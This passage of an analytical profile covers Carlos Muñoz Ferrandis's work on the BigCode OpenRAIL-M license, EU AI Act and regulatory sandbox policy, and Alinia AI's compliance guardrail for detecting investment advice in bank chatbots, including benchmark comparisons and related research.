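The catalog entry *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* dates the new license to May 4, 2023. BigCode's FAQ lists 13 co-authors, with Muñoz Ferrandis first. The others include Danish Contractor and Jenny Lee, from the earlier license, and Luis Villa, from the October panel. The rewrite was aimed at large companies' legal departments.

*Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) reports that corporate lawyers found the restrictions hard to interpret and to match with similar terms in their existing contracts. They also had to copy the restrictions word for word into customer agreements, which could mean rewriting standard contracts. A BigCode task force tested draft clauses against real commercial contracts to find where they conflicted.

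The new license therefore lets a company either pass on the original restrictions or write its own, as long as they "accomplish the same purpose". In the FAQ's example, a company builds a coding assistant on StarCoder and puts equivalent restrictions in the product documentation, which its contracts already require customers to follow. The company must still give recipients a copy of the license.

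The full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, contains further changes.

| Subject | BigScience licenses (2022) | BigCode license (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on restrictions | Original terms | Original or equivalent terms |
| Documentation | Mark changed files | Keep the model card, and document changes to the same standard or better |
| New versions of the model | Reasonable efforts to use the latest | No duty |
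| Suing over patents in the model | User loses the patent license | User loses all rights to the model |
| Malware | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Policing, justice, immigration, asylum | Use forbidden | Only fully automated decisions forbidden |
| Harm based on behavior or predicted traits | Forbidden if intended or if it is the effect | Forbidden if intended |
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden as a substitute for professional advice |

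The FAQ explains the first three changes and the malware clause, but its list of core modifications omits the other four, which matter a good deal to the firm with the fraud detector. If BLOOM had been licensed under the BigCode text, the firm could have sold its tool to the police, as long as an officer made the final decision. An insurer with a human reviewer would also be much safer, because an honest customer's lost payout would be an unintended effect. The new text made the license easier to adopt partly by loosening restrictions that governments and companies were likely to respect.

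By contrast, the change to the patent clause gives companies a much stronger reason not to sue over patents, because a company that sues now loses all rights to the model.

The license also accounts for the possibility that nobody owns copyright in model weights. It grants copyright and patent rights only "where and as applicable" and makes compliance with the restrictions a condition of those grants. It is also expressly a contract, so the licensor could still sue for breach if a court found no copyright. Users must accept the terms before downloading StarCoder, which makes the contract easier to prove, at least against the first recipient.

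It remains unclear what rights the BigCode license gives anyone other than the user and the licensor. The license describes itself as an agreement between those two parties and names no beneficiaries. *Open RAIL M Unclear* had compared a harassment victim's position to that of the Software Freedom Conservancy in its lawsuit against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy claims that buyers of a product can enforce the GPL as its intended beneficiaries.

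Letting each company reword the restrictions also means that a user three contracts removed from the original license may receive a paraphrase of a paraphrase, and the license doesn't appoint anyone to decide whether that wording is close enough to the original. *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* itself called for standardization to make such licenses clearer.

### Positions on the EU AI Act

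BigCode included the documentation duty in anticipation of the EU AI Act, which was still being negotiated. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed regulating general-purpose AI even if it was open source. The American think tank Brookings (2022) warned that the resulting liability would undermine open development. Muñoz Ferrandis concentrated on the exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses, and BigCode designed its license with that exemption in mind. But the license would have fit the exemption poorly, because its 14 restrictions do not include running a power station, an example of high-risk use he gave in 2023.

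*Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023) discussed the European Parliament's version of the act. Muñoz Ferrandis welcomed its exemption for open source "components", such as models and datasets, and its mention of model cards. His main objection was that it denied the exemption to foundation models, the large models on which others build. He argued that such models were becoming a commodity and that lawmakers needed more tangible measures than how powerful a model was. He accepted duties to document models and data, but thought a formal quality management system could be too expensive for small firms and research labs.

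He also believed that good model cards could supply much of the information the Act would demand. He cited RegCheck, an experimental tool for automating compliance checks by reading model cards. His Hugging Face profile later listed a demo called Model Card Regulatory Check, which showed a runtime error. Such tools can check whether a developer has written something about bias, but not whether it is true.

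In the column he used "open source AI" loosely, "for the sake of simplicity", to include models under licenses like his own. This left open whether the Parliament's exemption for "free and open-source" components would cover StarCoder, since BigCode's own FAQ acknowledges that its license is not open source.

Hugging Face took a joint position on the EU AI Act with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, LAION and Open Future. Organizations signed EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, so it shows Hugging Face's view but not necessarily that Muñoz Ferrandis helped draft it. The six objected that volunteer projects could not meet several of the Parliament's demands. For example, keeping documents for ten years is difficult for a group that is not a legal entity, as EleutherAI was not for almost three years. They proposed basic duties for every foundation model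 put into service or on the market, with heavier duties only for commercial models or those above a threshold.

The final Act also reserves its heavier duties for models that pose a systemic risk. Its exemption for open models is more lenient than the coalition had asked for, because the six members had listed technical documentation among the basic duties. Several governments and companies were lobbying over the same provisions, so it is hard to judge the coalition's influence from the resemblance.

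### Regulatory sandboxes

Muñoz Ferrandis ended his column by calling for more cooperation between lawmakers and developers, and mentioned sandboxes as one form of it. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a product under supervision and adjusted rules. A firm applies, agrees on a test plan, runs the test and receives an evaluation. The test usually lasts up to six months, during which the regulator may waive a rule or explain how it applies. Britain's financial regulator opened the first official sandbox in 2015.

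He had written about regulatory sandboxes by 2021 and advised the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, before joining Hugging Face. The resulting publications came out while he worked there. *Regulatory sandboxes can facilitate experimentation in artificial intelligence* (Muñoz Ferrandis and Perset, 2023), published on May 31, previewed a longer study. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed in July and credits him, as a consultant, with leading the drafting together with Karine Perset and Yuki Yokomori. Government delegates contributed to it and an OECD committee approved it, so its recommendations may not all be his own.

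The study drew most of its evidence from finance. Of the firms that completed the first British program, 40% later received funding. But regulators choose firms that are innovative and ready to test, and such firms might have found investors anyway. The programs also admit few firms. Britain's data protection regulator accepted 10 of 63 applicants in 2019.

Selection can also distort competition. Once Taiwan's financial regulator had admitted one firm, it would reject later applicants with similar business models as insufficiently innovative. The drafters warned that if the chosen firm held a patent, the sandbox might make its technology essential to competitors. This resembles the problem of standard-essential patents, with a regulator in place of the standards body.

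The study's most distinctive subject was compatibility between countries, which PLI also listed among his tasks at Hugging Face. A company that wants to sell an AI product in five countries may have to apply to five sandboxes, with different entry rules and possibly different verdicts. If it can choose, it may pick the most lenient one, which gives countries competing for investment a reason to be lenient. An international network of more than 50 financial institutions had been trying to build a shared sandbox since 2019, but only two companies had managed to join.

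The drafters suggested common entry criteria and common technical standards for the tests. They also looked to a World Trade Organization agreement that encourages countries to accept each other's technical regulations as equivalent if they serve the same goals. Sandboxes fall outside the agreement because it covers only mandatory rules about products. The drafters therefore asked whether governments might extend it or sign separate agreements to recognize each other's results. Recognizing test results seems realistic, since countries already do this for product certificates, but recognizing a waiver is much harder because one government would be letting another suspend its laws. The OECD has continued this work, and its *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* cites Muñoz Ferrandis's article with Perset on how sandboxes can link regulation to standards.

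The EU is the main test of whether common rules can work. Spain launched a pilot in 2022 to try out the AI Act before lawmakers had finished it. The Act as adopted in 2024 required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, its own or shared, in operation by August 2, 2026. The Act still applies inside these sandboxes. A firm that follows the supervising authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for any damage it causes. The European Commission sets common rules for entry, participation and exit, which addresses the fragmentation the OECD study described, at least within the EU. Outside the EU, the term "regulatory sandbox" still had no universally accepted definition in late 2025.

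## Alinia AI and public roles since 2023

In 2023, Muñoz Ferrandis and Ariadna Font Llitjós founded Alinia AI, which sells software that checks whether a company's AI assistant follows the rules that apply to it. Preqin's investment database entry, *Alinia AI, Inc*, places the company in New York. Its Spanish arm is in Barcelona and dates from 2024, according to Barcelona & Catalonia Startup Hub's *ALINIA AI EUROPE S.L*.

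Font, the chief executive, brought the engineering experience. She has a doctorate in language technology from Carnegie Mellon University, worked on Watson at IBM and then ran Twitter's machine learning platform. She told Sáez (2024), in *Los usuarios somos responsables de evitar que la IA perpetúe sesgos*, that her team had found a slight bias against women and Black people in Twitter's photo-cropping tool. Twitter then let users crop their own pictures.

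Muñoz Ferrandis brought legal expertise and experience governing open models at Hugging Face. According to Alinia's first funding announcement, Hugging Face co-founder and Alinia investor Thom Wolf thought the pair stood out because they could align an AI system with regulation and give authorities or partners evidence of compliance.

The product changed over time. An early biography of Font for 4YFN, a startup fair in Barcelona, mentions content moderation for publishers and marketplaces. In June 2024 the company was building a platform for evaluating AI applications at large companies, and by December 2025 it was concentrating on finance. In the interview with Sáez, Font's example of a company rule was that a brewer's chatbot should not recommend other brands of beer. Unlike that rule, many of a bank's rules come from legislation, so the move into finance made the legal side of the partnership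 more important.

### Funding and customers

| Announced | Amount | Lead investors | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5, 2024 | $2.4 million | Speedinvest, Precursor | KFund and individuals, including Hugging Face co-founders Clem Delangue and Thom Wolf and GitHub co-founder Tom Preston-Werner |
| December 4, 2025 | $7.5 million | Mouro Capital | Raise Seed For Good, Speedinvest, Precursor |

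Alinia closed its first round well before announcing it. In *TB Members Calling #92*, an early 2024 interview with Tech Barcelona, Font said the company had raised the money "before Christmas" and had just hired the last of its seven founding team members. She hoped to have more than 1,000 customers and 50 employees within two years.

Near the end of those two years, Alinia named two customers, Santander and the American fintech company Origin Financial. Capital Riesgo, a Spanish venture capital site, published Alinia and Mouro's announcement. In it, Santander's chief AI officer called Alinia "an essential building block for our AI strategy", and Origin's general counsel said it was working well. Neither said how many conversations the software checked or how many violations it caught.

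Santander, Alinia's largest named customer, also funds its lead investor, Mouro Capital. Mouro is independently managed, but Santander committed all $400 million of Mouro's third fund, and Alinia is one of that fund's first seven investments, according to FinTech Global's *Mouro Capital raises $400m to target AI and FinTech plays* (2026). Mouro's confidence in Alinia and Santander's praise are therefore not independent endorsements, although it is not unusual for a bank to back a supplier it finds useful.

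### How a guardrail differs from a license clause

A guardrail is software that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and flags or blocks whatever breaks a rule. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes one that a bank's developers built for its assistant, Ryt AI. A language model sorts each request into categories such as privacy breaches or harmful language, and stops the forbidden ones before they reach the parts of the system that carry out transactions.

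Alinia offers this as a hosted service. According to *Alinia*, a documentation page by the software company Mozilla.ai, a customer sends a single text or a whole conversation, chooses which checks to run, sets the thresholds, and gets back a verdict for each category.

The use restrictions in the BLOOM and StarCoder licenses legally bind users, but enforcing them requires someone to discover and pursue each breach. A guardrail can stop a forbidden message before the customer reads it.

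A guardrail only works if someone installs it. A person who downloads open weights to harass people will leave it out, and a bank annoyed by false alarms can raise the threshold. Guardrails therefore suit companies that already want to comply, usually because a regulator can punish them. License clauses, at least formally, also apply to people who don't want to comply.

Alinia's models are less open than the ones Muñoz Ferrandis worked on before. The company calls them proprietary, and customers need a key to use them. Mozilla.ai has added Alinia's service to any-guardrail, its toolkit for comparing guardrails, as *Integrating Alinia into any-guardrail for Multilingual AI Security* explains. Developers can test how Alinia's security model responds to attacks in English, Spanish and Catalan, but they cannot inspect its weights as they can with BLOOM.

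### Investment Guard

Alinia's main financial product checks whether a bank's AI assistant is giving investment advice. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines this as a personal recommendation about a transaction in a financial instrument, such as a share, bond or fund. A firm needs authorization to give such advice and must first assess whether the investment suits the client. An assistant that gives investment advice can therefore put the bank in breach of the law, even if the advice is good.

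ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, has published a briefing on what counts as investment advice. Better Finance, which represents individual investors, refers to ESMA's five tests for advice. There must be a recommendation, and it must concern a transaction in a financial instrument. The firm must present it as suitable for the client or base it on the client's circumstances. It must not be addressed only to the public, and the recipient must be acting as an investor.

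Alinia's *Investment Guard* describes a language model that the company trained further on MiFID II and its guidelines. The model checks for a recommendation, personalized information and a reference to a financial instrument. These checks correspond roughly to the first three tests, and the other two hardly matter when a bank's customer is chatting privately about her savings. The personalization check matches its legal test less closely. In law, telling a customer that a fund is "right for you" can be enough to meet that test, even if the firm knows nothing about her. Alinia does not explain whether its check would catch that.

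Suppose a customer asks her bank's assistant, "What is an ETF?" The assistant explains that an exchange-traded fund holds many shares or bonds and trades on an exchange like a single share. This is just education, because the assistant mentions a type of financial instrument but recommends nothing.

She then writes that she is 62, retires in three years, has €40,000 in savings and cannot afford to lose much of it. The assistant says that people close to retirement often hold more bonds than shares. This reply is closer to the line because it responds to her circumstances, but it still does not recommend a particular investment.

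Finally she asks which fund she should buy, and the assistant names a government bond ETF and says it would suit her. All three checks are now positive. The guardrail can block the reply, and the bank can have the assistant refer her to a licensed adviser instead.

The case is harder if the last reply only states that this ETF has fluctuated less than the other two the bank sells. On its own, this is a factual comparison, but the customer has just explained her situation and asked what to buy, so she will probably take it as an answer. A guardrail can detect this only if it checks the whole conversation, and even with that context a lawyer might hesitate to classify the reply.

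### The company's benchmark

Alinia tested Investment Guard in English, Spanish and Catalan on its own data, which legal experts had labeled. The scores below are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine recall (the share of real violations a tool catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct).

| Tool | F1 score | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Investment Guard | 0.73–0.77 | about 175 ms |
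| Mistral's financial advice detector | 0.55–0.58 | about 190 ms |
| Google's financial content tool | 0.66–0.68 | not given |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the MiFID II definition | 0.77–0.84 | about 545 ms |

The comparison with Mistral and Google is weak evidence about quality because their tools detect different things. As Alinia itself points out, Mistral's tool flags any financial advice and Google's flags any financial content. Both therefore raise false alarms when the target is investment advice alone.

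GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, matched or beat Alinia's specialized product with only the legal definition in its instructions. Alinia's advantage was speed. The company claimed its product was roughly four times as fast, but its own figures put the ratio at about three.

A score of 0.75 would also leave a bank with plenty of work. If half of the test items contained advice and the tool had 75% recall and precision, it would miss a quarter of the violations and wrongly flag a quarter of the harmless items. At those rates, if a bank had 10,000 conversations a day and 200 contained advice, the tool would catch 150 and miss 50, but flag 2,450 harmless ones. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more violations through.

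### Do generic guardrails miss local rules?

In the December 2025 announcement, Muñoz Ferrandis argued that generic guardrails "miss nuanced violations tied to business realities in specific jurisdictions". His example was investment advice under the EU regulation that supplements MiFID II.

Independent tests support his view of existing products. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested general guardrails on 27 categories of rules based on the EU AI Act. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail averaged an F1 score of 0.28 and Meta's Llama Guard 2 scored 0.48. A small version of Llama Guard 3 stayed close to its average of 0.50 in every category, about what guessing would achieve if half the examples were violations. The test did not cover investment advice, and newer guardrails may do better.

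In *Between the Lines*, Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) at the asset manager BlackRock looked at investment advice itself. They had language models write conversations of five or ten turns. In some, the advice became more explicit step by step. In others, no single message was advice on its own, but the messages together amounted to advice. A language model then classified each conversation by whether it contained advice, with or without six labeled examples. The table shows the share of advisory conversations it identified.

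| Advice | Length | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds step by step | 5 turns | 92% | 95% | 92% |
| Builds step by step | 10 turns | 75% | 90% | 83% |
| Spread over the conversation | 5 turns | 54% | 63% | 83% |
| Spread over the conversation | 10 turns | 42% | 75% | 84% |

Without examples, the model missed more than half of the long conversations in which the advice was spread out. When the task was to find financial advice in general, it caught 86% of the equivalent conversations. This fits Muñoz Ferrandis's argument, since the narrower legal category was harder to detect. Giving the model six examples similar to the conversation it was checking closed most of the gap. In long conversations, it then caught spread-out advice about as often as advice that built up step by step.

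A guardrail seems to need the right legal definition and good examples. But a bank could give both to a general model, so it doesn't necessarily need a specialized product. Alinia's stronger selling points are speed and not having to maintain the system in-house.

The BlackRock results also have limits. Li and colleagues used American rules, relied on language models instead of lawyers to produce the reference labels, and did not test Alinia's software. They reported only recall, and a tool that flagged every conversation would score 100% on that measure. Alinia has not published a separate result for advice spread over a conversation, so its performance on the harder version of the ETF example is unknown.

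### Can staff read the conversations?

In *Safe and Compliant Deployment of Financial AI Agents at Full Scale* (2026), an FF News interview from the Banking Transformation Summit, Muñoz Ferrandis also argued that nobody can fully predict what a generative model will output, and that a bank's compliance department is too small to check millions of conversations by hand.

The arithmetic supports his point. Alinia gives the example of an assistant that talks to 10,000 users a day. At three minutes per conversation, reading them all would take 500 hours, a day's work for more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. A bank could read a sample instead, which would reveal common faults but not stop a bad answer from reaching a customer.

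Automatic checks do not remove the need for people, however. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Debevoise, warns that investment firms run a significant compliance risk under US rules if they use AI agents without meaningful human oversight and review. Reviewers may also miss errors if software chooses which conversations they read. Li and colleagues found that their model often gave wrong judgments about spread-out advice with high confidence, so a reviewer who saw only the low-confidence cases would miss many of the errors.

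### The delay to the EU AI Act

In December 2025, Muñoz Ferrandis said that Alinia was developing ready-made guardrails for finance and insurance uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

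The delay weakens immediate demand for those guardrails, since a bank has less reason to buy a compliance tool more than a year before the duty begins. It does not affect Investment Guard in the same way, because MiFID II already applies. On May 30, 2024, ESMA issued guidance on how the directive's duties apply to firms that use AI to serve retail clients, according to Walkers' *Initial guidance on the use of AI in the provision of investment services* (2024). The AI Act's duty to tell people they are talking to a machine also took effect in August 2026 for new systems.

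The rules on investment services may also change. Legal scholars writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2026) see a gap between these rules and the EU's rules on AI, and call for a "MiFID III". If lawmakers redefined investment advice, Alinia would have to retrain its main product.

In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines that revive an idea Muñoz Ferrandis proposed in 2022, that developers could stay out of the high-risk category by ruling out high-risk uses. According to Mayer Brown, a system marketed for broad use counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes those uses. Providers would state the exclusions in documents such as instructions and sales material. A written restriction could therefore have regulatory value again, and a guardrail could help enforce it.

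### Current post and public roles

Muñoz Ferrandis, a co-founder of Alinia AI, was still its chief operating officer when FF News published its interview, no later than early June 2026. This is the latest dated confirmation of his post.

He also belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts as of December 2024, according to his AI, Data & Analytics Network biography for a keynote panel on trends in generative AI. The other speakers on the December 5 panel came from Microsoft and the advertising group WPP. His last known article for the OECD, on BigCode, dates from August 2023.

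He has no known teaching post and has no known articles or research papers from 2025 or 2026. His known public statements from those years are his quotes in Alinia's funding announcement and the summit interview, both of which promote the company's products.
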